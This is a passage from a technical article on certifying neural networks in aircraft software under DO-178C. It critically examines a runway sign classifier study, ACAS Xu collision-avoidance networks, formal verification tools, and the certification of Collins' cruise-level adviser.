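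That note is easy to over-read, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the user group that RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up for these standards, clarified it in a 2018 topic paper, *FTP1002*. The paper is informational and not official policy. It says that an applicant who uses simulation takes on three extra objectives: reviewers must confirm that the simulation cases are correct, that the procedures are correct, and that the results are correct with every discrepancy explained. The original objectives still apply, and the reviews must establish that the simulation fulfils them. A high test score therefore does not count towards accuracy until the applicant has shown why it demonstrates accuracy.

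Training the network at system level does not exempt it from the software rules either. An engineering company raised a similar idea with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, in comments on a draft memorandum written shortly before DO-178C came out. EASA replied that when a design model replaces the software requirements and design, the applicant must still carry out the software activities on the model. It added that simulating a model cannot verify anything about the target computer.

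### Two gaps that Level D ignores

Test data leaves two gaps, both of which Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge. The first is traceability. A trace has to link the network's behavior to the part of the design that produces it and the requirement that calls for it. Testing shows only what the network did with each image, so adding more images does not help establish those links.

The second gap is coverage, and the scheme itself causes part of it. From Level C upward, tests have to cover every low-level requirement. In the braking example, an engineer can check off LLR-1 to LLR-5. When the network itself serves as the low-level requirements, there are no separate statements to check off, so nobody can say what share of the requirements a test set has covered. Structural coverage of the code is still achievable, but engineers learn almost nothing from it, as the braking network showed.

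Neither gap matters at Level D, which has no objectives for low-level requirements or code structure. The network is just as hard to read at Level D as at Level A, but the standard requires less evidence where a failure would do little harm. An argument that relies on this doesn't apply at the higher levels. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) likewise limits its proposal to low-criticality systems.

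### The Level D classifier

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel) describes three hypothetical products that use the same network. The first reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, and would need Level D. The second warns the pilot about important signs, such as "do not enter", and brakes the aircraft if the pilot doesn't react. The pilot can override it, so Level C would be enough. The third steers an aircraft with no pilot and would need Level A or B.

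The team built the first. Its network, YOLOv2, is a compact detector that processes the whole image in one pass. It takes a 128-by-128-pixel image and returns each sign's class, mandatory (red) or information (yellow), and a bounding box, the rectangle around the sign. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the wording inside the box.

No public collection of airport sign images existed, so the team made one with FlightGear, an open-source flight simulator. A script placed a virtual camera at varying distances, offsets and angles from signs at four airports, in different weather and at different times of day. It produced about 1,000 images, of which the team kept 500: 275 for training, 75 for tuning and 150 for testing. They added about 50 real frames from YouTube videos of taxiing aircraft and labelled them by hand. The network scored above 99 per cent on the synthetic and real test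 images combined, exceeding the required 95 per cent.

Eleven development and verification objectives apply at Level D, and Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that their workflow can meet them all. In the case study they worked on eight. The other three, which they left to conventional methods, were developing an architecture, producing the executable code and showing that the code is compatible with the aircraft's computer. Test data provided the evidence for two of the eight, compliance with the high-level requirements and robustness to abnormal inputs. The remaining six depended on written requirements and on people reviewing text, training images and test sets.

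Both test scores miss some failures. Dmitriev and colleagues call the first one precision, but they define it as correct detections divided by the number of signs present. That is the usual definition of recall, and it ignores signs the network reports where none exist. The robustness score covers darkness, poor visibility and lettered objects that are not airport signs. In poor visibility the network passes if it finds the sign or reports nothing, so a detector that never reported anything would score 100 per cent. This is defensible for a pilot's aid, where a missed sign does little harm, but in the braking version missing a "do not enter" sign is the failure that matters most.

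The written requirements for the system and the network also don't match. The system must recognise signs less than 75 metres away, but the corresponding network requirement covers signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. The system must also recognise signs up to 20 degrees to either side. If one 128-pixel-wide image covers that whole angle, a sign one metre tall is only about 2 pixels high at 75 metres and doesn't reach 10 pixels until the aircraft is within about 18 metres. A network could therefore satisfy its own requirement and still miss signs across three-quarters of the distance the system requirement covers.

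Dmitriev and colleagues chose the system figures arbitrarily, so the mismatch reflects the method more than their engineering. DO-178C has an objective for catching such errors, which is that high-level requirements comply with system requirements. The researchers counted it as implicitly satisfied because the network's written requirements served as both. DO-331 permits this merger, but the merger removed a comparison that would have exposed the problem with simple arithmetic.

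### Two networks and a monitor

For the braking version, the team used architectural mitigation, in which redundancy and monitors keep one component's failure from causing the whole system to fail. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposed combining it with verification methods specific to machine learning. The team then built the system in *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023). They reasoned that if two networks are dissimilar enough, each needs to meet only Level D for the pair to serve a Level C function.

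| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| **Type** | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may hold a sign and then classifies them |
| **Main image-processing part** | DarkNet-19, with 19 layers | ResNet50, with 50 layers |
| **Images** | From FlightGear | From X-Plane, a commercial simulator also used in pilot training |
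| **Programming environment** | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed the two networks, and the team kept the image collections in separate repositories to prevent leaks between them. The requirements also call for dissimilar hardware and for different people to verify each network.

Faster R-CNN achieved an average precision of 100 per cent on its test set. Precision here seems to have its usual meaning, the share of reported signs that are real. The team set the detector to report only signs with a confidence score of at least 95 per cent, which tends to raise precision and lower recall, the share of real signs that are detected. They published no recall figure, so the detector could have missed many signs despite its perfect precision.

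The monitor is a short piece of conventional logic. If the two networks give the same class and their boxes overlap enough, it passes on the first network's output. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures overlap as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This ratio is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. For two boxes of the same size, with one shifted sideways by half its width, it is one third.

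To choose the threshold, the team measured the overlap between the two networks' boxes on the FlightGear test images. The values fitted a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 5.88 and 3.01. The paper gives its mean as 0.66, which is right, and its standard deviation as 0.54, which is impossible: no quantity that stays between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation above 0.5. The correct value follows from the parameters:

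```
variance = (5.88 × 3.01) / (8.89² × 9.89) = 0.0226
standard deviation = √0.0226 = 0.15
```

The team wanted the system to be available more than 95 per cent of the time and set the threshold at 0.32. On the fitted curve, about 98.2 per cent of overlaps reach 0.32, so the choice meets the target with room to spare. A threshold of about 0.39 would have given 95 per cent. The Level D tests had counted a detection as correct only if the network's box overlapped the true one by more than 0.5. At that threshold, the monitor would block about 15 per cent of outputs. (Disagreements about the class would lower all these figures.)

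The misprint does no harm, but the team's choice of threshold is a weakness because they picked it to limit how often the monitor interrupts. How often a wrong output gets past the monitor matters more for a safety argument, and the team doesn't report that figure.

### The 23 objectives for Level C

Dmitriev and colleagues list 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D. They leave out the objectives on source code, which they regard as no harder to meet for a network than for other software. They count 14 as met directly, 4 as covered at the level of the model and 5 as justified by the architecture. In their table, however, they use the architecture to justify only four of those five. For the fifth, on the data and control links between components, they write that conventional analysis could meet the objective but that they didn't attempt it.

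| Basis of the claim | Objectives | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **Running the networks on test data** | Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones; they are accurate and consistent; algorithms are accurate; the architecture is compatible with the high-level requirements; the architecture is consistent | 5 |
| **Peer review of written requirements** | High-level requirements are verifiable and conform to standards; their algorithms are accurate | 3 |
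| **Peer review of the networks** | Low-level requirements conform to standards; so does the architecture | 2 |
| **Review of the tests** | Simulation cases, procedures and results are correct | 3 |
| **Treating the networks as the design** | Low-level requirements exist | 1 |
| **Work on the model in place of the executable code** | The code complies with the low-level requirements and is robust; test procedures and test results are correct | 4 |
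| **Two networks and a monitor** | Developers identify derived low-level requirements and report them; low-level requirements are traceable; tests cover them; tests cover every statement of the code | 4 |
| **Outside the study** | Tests cover data and control coupling | 1 |

The first five rows of the table make up the 14 direct claims. Test data is the main evidence for only five of them, and the other nine depend on reviews or on the decision to call the network a design. The two claims from peer review of the networks are odd, because nobody can read the weights. Reviewers can check a network's type, layers and input size against a standard, but it is much less clear what it would mean for several million weights to conform to a standard for writing requirements.

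The four objectives covered at model level are more promising than they look. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest back-to-back testing. Engineers run the same images through the network on a desktop computer and through the finished code on the aircraft's computer, then compare the outputs. Nobody has to label the images, because the desktop network's output is the expected result. The network works very well as a low-level requirement here because it specifies exactly what the code should compute. The team didn't run this test on target hardware, and EASA's reply rules out counting desktop results as evidence about the target computer.

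In the four rows that appeal to the architecture, the substitute answers a different question from the objective. Take derived requirements. Developers report them so that safety engineers learn about any behaviour that no higher requirement called for. Two networks and a monitor produce no list of such behaviour. They reduce the chance that one network's odd behaviour will reach the brakes, which is useful, but the safety engineers still don't know what the odd behaviour is. (By the team's own mapping, none of these four objectives had a counterpart in EASA's 2023 guidance on machine learning.)

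The argument depends on the architecture in a second place. If two dissimilar Level D networks can together make up a Level C function, the extra objectives for low-level requirements don't apply to either network, and the gaps don't matter. This requires the networks to fail independently, and the four rows have no justification if they don't.

### Tracing images to requirements

The team traced images to requirements because nobody can do this with weights. The data requirements covered three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for the camera's distance, height and sideways offset. The team tagged every image with the conditions it showed and wrote a tool, DataTrace, to link the tags to the requirements and count the images for each requirement.

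Aravantinos and Diehl proposed a similar idea. They pointed out that tracing every image of a city street to a requirement about "urban context" doesn't justify any particular image. They proposed an intermediate document, a domain coverage model, that splits the context into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. A part is too broad to be informative if too many images trace to it, and too narrow to cover if too few do.

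The matrix that the tool produced includes these counts:

| Condition | Images | Total |
|---|---|---|
| **Time of day** | Dawn 180, morning 156, afternoon 72, dusk 144 | 552 |
| **Weather** | Fair 228, rain 108, snow 48, fog 96 | 480 |
| **Distance** | One tag | 552 |
| **Height above ground** | One tag | 552 |

The totals for time of day and weather should match, but they differ by 72. This means 72 images have no weather tag, unless some images have two. There are exactly 72 afternoon images, so perhaps someone forgot to tag that batch, though it could be a coincidence. The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy. Adding up the counts is enough to find it, and traceability is meant to expose this kind of error.

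The matrix can also reveal thin coverage, such as the 48 images of snow, and images that don't trace to any requirement. The FlightGear images in the Level D study came from four airports, including Anchorage, which is not on the Level C list. If any Anchorage images remain in the reused collection, an upward trace would reveal them.

The totals don't show how many images cover each combination of conditions. The matrix lists 48 snow images and 48 San Diego images, and they could be the same 48. Three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day make 48 combinations, or about 11 images each on average. Adding the bands for distance, height and offset makes 1,296 combinations, so more than half have no image in a set of 552. The distance and height tags are too broad in the way Aravantinos and Diehl warned about, because each tag applies to every image instead of separating the three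 bands.

A matrix also can't show a condition that the requirements leave out. The data requirements specify images taken from 10 to 16 metres away. That range suits a network that needs signs at least 10 pixels high, but the team had carried over the Level D requirements unchanged, including the one about 75 metres. A dataset could therefore meet every data requirement without including any signs photographed from more than 16 metres away.

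The trace also ends at the training image. An anonymous reviewer for the SAFECOMP conference, which rejected the paper by Aravantinos and Diehl, objected that a domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil its requirements. The objection is fair, because a complete matrix shows only that the training data included snow, not what the network learned from it.

Aravantinos and Diehl's second proposal concerns the weights themselves. Because developers reach a network by trial and error, they would record each version with its score and a justification for the change from the previous one, which would give a reviewer some reasoning to read. But a developer could present the last version as the first attempt, as Aravantinos and Diehl admit. A history of improving scores also can't reveal a function that nobody asked for.

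### Simulating a model that nobody can read

DO-331 was written with readable models in mind, and a vendor's account of current practice shows how much that matters. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* goes through the design objectives for models drawn in its SCADE tool. To show that the model complies with the high-level requirements, engineers simulate it, review it and measure which parts the simulation exercised. To show that it is accurate and consistent, they use automatic checks of the diagram's syntax and meaning, peer review and the coverage results. The paper doesn't list simulation as a separate method for showing accuracy and consistency. For traceability, engineers review the recorded links.

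When reviewers can read a model, simulation confirms what they already understand. Someone who has read the braking rule as a diagram knows what it does between the simulated points, because the same few blocks apply everywhere. Twenty well-chosen cases are therefore plenty. Testing a network at a gap of 30 metres shows only how it behaves at 30 metres. The result at 31 metres will probably be similar, but that is an assumption no review has established. Reviewers cannot read the network or use the coverage measure that depends on recognisable parts, so verification depends entirely on simulation.

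This weakens the case more for some objectives than for others. The case for compliance is the strongest, because a high-level requirement to detect at least 95 per cent of signs describes inputs and outputs, and labelled images are the natural way to check it if they resemble what the camera will see. The case for accuracy is weaker, because reviewers check whether each low-level requirement is right, while a test score shows only that the network is right about most of a sample. Test data provide little evidence of consistency, though they might catch a network that gives different answers to two nearly identical images.

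Dmitriev and colleagues originally claimed, cautiously, that testing can "assist with some verification objectives", and that claim still holds after the comparison. The table for Level C goes further and lists accuracy and consistency as achieved through testing.

### Data sets as requirements and as tests

Both case studies treat data sets as part of the high-level requirements, because the training images determine what the network does. This gives people something to review. In the Level D study, the network scored worse on the test images than on the tuning images, so the team examined the failures and found misplaced boxes in their own labels. They also found conditions with too few training images, and added more.

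Adding images is normal practice in machine learning, but it is hard to reconcile with treating the images as requirements. In ordinary development, developers usually respond to a failed test by changing the code and keeping the requirement. Here they changed the requirement instead, enlarging the collection step by step from 100 images to 500, until the network reached the required score on the test set.

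By that point the test set had helped to shape the network. In the usual practice Aravantinos and Diehl describe, developers use the tuning images as often as they like but the test images only once, when they plan no more changes. The runway team's split was also weak because the script photographed each sign from many positions and the team shuffled the images at random before dividing them. Two views of the same sign could easily end up in different sets, so the network may have scored well partly by recognising signs it had trained on.

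The same worry applies to the real images. The team tested the network on them and then used them for further training, but doesn't say whether the reported score of more than 99 per cent was measured before or after that training. Either way, fifty images are far too few to support a claim about rare failures, and Dmitriev and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate the concept, not to test exhaustively.

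An independent source of test images would remove most of the circularity, and the team had one by the time of the Level C study. It could have tested each network on images from the other's simulator. Faster R-CNN, which trained only on X-Plane images, did process the FlightGear test images when the team measured how well the boxes overlapped. Its score against the true labels for those images would have been the most informative number in the study, but the paper doesn't report it. Even a new simulator only helps with conditions that somebody has thought to list, because both image collections were built to the same data requirements.

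### Whether the two networks fail together

Software engineers tried this kind of redundancy long before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification and a voter compares the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs developed independently fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that each version was extremely reliable, but that several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. In the original paper, as quoted by the embedded-systems engineer Jack Ganssle, Knight and Leveson rejected independence for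 this program at the 99 per cent confidence level.

Versions that share no mistake can still fail together more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that each of two networks misses one sign in a hundred. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same sign once in 10,000. But suppose that one image in ten shows fog, and that each network misses one foggy sign in ten and no others. Each still misses one sign in a hundred overall. Even if their misses on foggy signs are independent, both networks miss the same sign once in 1,000, ten times as often as before.

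The monitor can't help in those cases because it responds to disagreement between the two networks, and their outputs agree when both detect nothing. The aircraft rolls past the sign with no warning and no invalid output.

Dmitriev and colleagues can reply that their networks differ in more ways than Knight and Leveson's programs did. Those programmers each wrote a version from the same specification, using the same method. The sign classifier's networks find signs in different ways, and different people trained them using different simulators. An error in how FlightGear draws red signs can't affect the network trained with X-Plane. These are good reasons to expect fewer shared failures than two copies of YOLOv2 would have. A pair with some shared failures can still be much safer than a single network, and the pilot can also see the sign.

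The networks still share a list of airports, weather conditions and distances, so anything the list omits is missing from both. They may also share pretraining data, because developers commonly start both kinds of detector from weights already fitted to the same public photographs. The paper doesn't say whether this team did.

The team's only measurement in support of dissimilarity is the spread of overlaps between the two networks' boxes. This shows how far apart the networks place a sign that both have found, but not how often both miss a sign or put it in the wrong class. Interest in the general question of whether different versions fail together is growing again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap enough for people to experiment with many at once. Testing this for the sign classifier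 would have taken almost no extra work, because both networks had already processed the same labelled FlightGear images and the team only had to count the signs that both got wrong.

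## Networks that replace a known calculation: ACAS Xu and a cruise-level adviser

The runway sign team had to supply the correct answer for every test image, because no formula can identify the sign in a picture. Some other aviation networks imitate an existing calculation that is too large or too slow for the aircraft's computer. Developers can use that calculation as the test oracle. They can run it on any input and compare its answer with the network's, so they can generate as many test cases as they need. If the network has only a few input variables, they can also prove statements about every input in a range.

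The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X.

### From score tables to 45 networks

ACAS Xu's horizontal logic issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading relative to the drone's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

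Long before the flight, an optimisation program goes through millions of combinations of these quantities and, for each one, scores each advisory by weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts. In the air, the software finds the nearest stored combination and picks the advisory with the best score.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain why the table is hard to install. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 still leaves 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 gigabytes. They estimated that it would have to be under 120 megabytes to fit on older certified avionics. They trained one large network to reproduce the table's scores, and it needed only 2.4 megabytes. Its advisory differed from the table's at about 2 per cent of the stored points.

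The network was also 50 times slower than looking up the answer in the table. So they divided the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, and trained a small network on each part, with the other five quantities as inputs. Only one of the 45 networks runs at a time, which made the system as fast as the table lookup.

The small networks did not work well at first. Julian and colleagues compared successive versions with the table in ten million simulated encounters:

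| | Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Score table** | 1.47 | 2.7% |
| **First 45 networks** | 1.85 | 4.8% |
| **After removing a discontinuity from the scores** | 1.56 | 4.4% |
| **After also training on the table's final advisories** | 1.45 | 3.1% |

The first set of networks had about 25 per cent more near collisions than the table it imitated, partly because a penalty in the scores switched on abruptly when the two aircraft were on course to pass within 4,000 feet. A network computes a continuous function, so it copies sudden jumps badly. The engineers took the penalty out of the training data and added it back to the network's output with a few lines of arithmetic. DO-178C reviewers look for discontinuities in algorithms for much the same reason. People could find this one because they could read the calculation that the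 network was copying.

The final networks did slightly better than the table on near collisions. If every encounter counts equally, the difference is about 21 events out of nearly 1,500, which is probably too few to show that the networks are safer.

### Testing against the table

Each entry in the table works like a low-level requirement, specifying the advice for one state, such as a strong right turn. A tester can count the entries and report what share the tests cover, which nobody could do for the sign classifier.

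The tests are also fast. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) worked with five ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory, each with nearly 90 million states. A network took an average of 1.6 microseconds per state on a desktop computer. At that rate, a tester could compare the networks with every entry in all five tables in about 12 minutes.

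They compared five of the 45 networks with the tables in this way. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table's answer was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it was a turn. Most states need no turn, so one overall score would have hidden the weakness in the states where the system has to act.

The low figures call for some caution because a reference calculation is a good oracle only if it produced the training data. The networks may have learned from a different version of the tables, since Julian and colleagues' table had 120 million points in total, far fewer than the five tables in the 2026 comparison. Boniol and colleagues also don't state whether they compared each network only with the part of the table it was trained for.

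A mismatch between the network and the table is not always dangerous. Julian and colleagues' large network differed from the table at 2 per cent of points, yet it had fewer near collisions in simulation (1.27 per 10,000 encounters, against 1.55 for the table). They attribute such gains to the network's smoother behaviour between the stored points, where the table jumps to the nearest entry. But under DO-178C the table is the requirement, so an applicant would have to explain each mismatch or change the table.

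Comparing the network with every table entry still leaves the inputs between entries untested. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) includes a simple solution among its methods for low-complexity functions. The software can round every input to a point in the data before passing it to the network. The network then receives only tested inputs, but rounding also removes the smoothness that made the network outperform the table.

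### Proving a property

The other way to deal with the gaps is formal verification, which covers a whole region of inputs at once. Somebody first has to write down what should be true there. Boniol and colleagues give this example, with distances in feet and angles in radians:

```
IF    8500 <= distance <= 62000
      -3.1416 <= direction of intruder <= -3.1316    (directly behind)
      -0.06 <= relative heading <= 0.06              (flying the same way)
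      intruder's speed <= own speed
THEN  advisory = clear of conflict
```

An intruder that is well behind the drone and no faster cannot catch up, so the drone does not need to turn. The network should therefore give its best score to the advisory not to turn. A verification tool checks this property by searching the region of inputs that describe such encounters for one where another advisory scores better. If it finds one, anybody can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in the region.

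The braking network from earlier is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the property is that the car never brakes at gaps of 80 to 120 metres and closing speeds of 0 to 20 metres per second. The difficulty in any such network is the step that replaces negative totals with zero, because each unit follows one formula when its total is positive ("on") and another when it is negative ("off"). In this region, the lowest possible totals of the first three units are 30.28, 56.6 and 14, so they are always on. The highest possible total of the fourth is −7.2, so it is always off. The whole network therefore reduces to one linear formula:

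```
demand = 0.50*(0.64*speed + 0.36*gap + 1.48)
       - 0.40*(0.30*speed + 0.70*gap + 0.60)
       + 0.25*(-0.80*speed + 0.40*gap - 2.00)
       = 0
```

The terms cancel, so the property holds at every point in the region. With the faulty weight of 0.69 instead of 0.70, the sum is 0.004 × gap, and the tool would report a counterexample such as a gap of 100 metres, where the demand is 0.4. Neither full neuron coverage nor a data-flow diagram had revealed this fault.

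A larger region takes more work. To prove that the demand stays between 0 and 1 for gaps of 0 to 120 metres and the same speeds, the tool has to consider that the third and fourth units could each be on or off:

| Third unit | Fourth unit | Inputs in this case | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Shortfall below 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Shortfall from 0 to 10 metres | Shortfall ÷ 10 |
| Off | On | Shortfall above 10 metres | 1 |
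| On | On | None | Not applicable |

All the cases satisfy the property. Deleting the last weight changes the demand in the third row to the shortfall divided by 10, which exceeds 1, so the tool finds a counterexample.

Two undecided units give four cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so the number of cases could reach 2 to the power of 300, and no computer can work through them one at a time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, got round this with a method that avoids most of the splitting:

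1. The tool represents each unit by two variables, its total and the value it passes on.
2. It uses the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear equations and inequalities, to find values that fit the weights and the region. At first it ignores the rule about negative totals.
3. It looks for a unit that breaks the rule, for instance one with a total of −2 that passes on 0.5, and corrects one of the two variables. This may upset other values, which it then repairs.
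4. Along the way it narrows the range of each total. If a total can no longer change sign, the tool marks the unit as permanently on or off.
5. If it has had to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case.
6. It stops when all the values fit together, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has ended in a contradiction, which gives a proof.

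Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

### The results from 2017

They tried ten properties on the ACAS Xu networks. Six of them show the range of outcomes:

| Property | Outcome | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
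| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| In one set of encounters with the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
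| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | Timed out |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

The last failure was a real defect, because the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Boniol and colleagues have since shown that the property holds in their table for that previous advisory, so the proof attempt seems to have caught an error in how the network reproduced the table.

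For the 35 failures in the second row, by contrast, the engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the system is biased towards repeating its last advisory and may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The property they had written was too strict. That can happen with any requirement, but someone independent should judge the counterexamples, because a developer could otherwise explain away each one by declaring the property wrong.

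Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that their tool used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could make its proofs wrong. They measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, which increases confidence in the proofs but does not guarantee them.

### Verifiers in 2026

The run times above are out of date. Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round, whose results were announced in July, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 questions about the 45 networks, and the organisers allowed six hours in total, or about two minutes per question. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate bounds on every unit and splits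 cases only where the bounds are too loose.

Other benchmarks use much larger networks. The tasks set in the competition show what researchers attempt, not what the tools solved. The properties also change as the inputs become less meaningful, as the descriptions collected by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, make clear:

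| Network | Weights | Inputs | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ACAS Xu** | 13,000 each | 5 | Is the advisory right everywhere in this region? |
| **Remaining life of an aircraft component** | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Does the estimate stay within the expected range, and does it move in the right direction as the sensor readings change? |
| **Small vision transformer** | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Does the label stay the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255? |
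| **VGG-16 image classifier** | 138 million | 150,528 | Does the label stay the same if one or more pixels change slightly? |

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, contributed the second row. Its properties come from the physics, because an engineer who knows how the component wears out can say what the estimate should do. The properties in the last two rows require only that the answer be stable, even if it is wrong. Kaulen and colleagues report that the two vision transformers label about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

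An applicant who offers a proof in place of a review must also show that the tool is trustworthy. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one. It needs such rules because, under the tolerances of earlier years, the judges could in principle have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for the same question. Ladner and colleagues tightened the check in 2026, but they point out that many tools assume exact arithmetic while real computers round, so tests on the aircraft's own computer are still necessary. The developers of the second-place verifier built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. This makes tools easier to obtain, but it also gives an authority reason to ask how they were built.

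### Falling back to the table

A hybrid design from Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, uses both the network and the original tables in flight. The designers divide the inputs into small regions and check whether the network's advisories agree with the tables in each one. The aircraft uses the network in the regions that pass and the tables in the rest, so it has to store only the parts of the tables that cover the regions that fail. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, call this design a Safety Net and say that it saves memory while ensuring that the compressed data are correct.

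This helps traceability more than anything in the sign classifier study. The weights are no easier to trace, but a network that agrees with the table throughout a region cannot perform an unintended function there.

The hybrid version of a table needs much more memory than the networks alone. Boniol and colleagues quote at least 65 megabytes for the hybrid, compared with half a megabyte for the networks and 944 megabytes for the original table. Five hybrid tables of that size would take at least 325 megabytes, well above the 120 that Julian and colleagues hoped to fit into older equipment.

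Boniol and colleagues propose storing the advisories in binary decision diagrams instead of a network. A binary decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that merges any branches with identical outcomes. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so the diagrams shrink to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes per table without losing any information. The generated program has about 1.5 million lines of C, which is too much for a person to review, so the team compared its output with every entry in the corresponding table.

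Salay and Czarnecki's rule for cars is to use conventional programs wherever they are adequate. Under that rule, the diagrams weaken the case for using networks in ACAS Xu, but they don't remove it. When several aircraft are nearby, the system has to combine the scores for each of them, and the diagrams store only the best-scoring advisory, not the scores.

### Errors in the reference

A network that copies the score table perfectly also copies its mistakes. Julian and colleagues found that the table often gave a turn, then "clear of conflict", then another turn for the same intruder, because it ended alerts too early. They had to correct the table before training the later networks. Comparing the network with the table could not have revealed the fault, since both would have given the same advisories.

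Properties can reveal an error in the tables because they come from a separate source. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties on the tables themselves and found that several fail. One of these requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues had proved in 2017 that a single network satisfies this property. In the tables, it holds for three of the five previous advisories but fails if the last advisory was a weak or strong right turn. This doesn't contradict the 2017 proof, which may have concerned a case where the table complies. People still have to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

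DO-178C does not help with that decision, because it takes the system's requirements as given. If the table is the requirement, the system engineers and safety assessors are responsible for the decision.

A Boeing collision-avoidance network appears to have been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results, so its developers had no table of correct answers to check it against. Cofer, who works at Collins, reports that he, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev analysed the network with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction that comes within 2,750 metres. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which was unintended.

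That is a serious fault in a collision-avoidance system, and it was found because somebody thought to ask about oncoming aircraft. If the team had checked only the first property, their proof would have been valid but the network would still have been dangerous. Collins and Boeing also demonstrated a collision-avoidance system with a monitor that predicts where each plan would lead and can switch from the network to a conventional backup planner. They also tested it with a deliberately defective network. Such a monitor can catch failures that nobody listed as properties, provided its predictions are right.

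### The cruise-level adviser

Collins has taken a simpler network to the FAA, a recommended cruise level function that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe it in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* as a compact neural network that replaces an algorithm needing much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is at Level D.

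Collins began with a white paper for the FAA that described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work). The paper also explained where the data came from and how the team selected them and trained the network, and it gave test results to show that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements. This approach is close to Cofer's 2023 proposal for low-criticality functions, which was to treat the software as a black box and test it against its requirements.

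The two sides recorded the outcome in an issue paper, the document in which the FAA and an applicant settle a question that existing guidance doesn't answer. Issue paper SP06883WI-Q sets out an agreed means of compliance and applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The requirements were not relaxed for the network even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

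Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel in 2025 that the company chose a function with no new capability in order to test the certification process. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports him saying that the effort took more than a year of direct work with the FAA. That is a long time for a function that suggests an altitude, but later applicants may benefit from the precedent.

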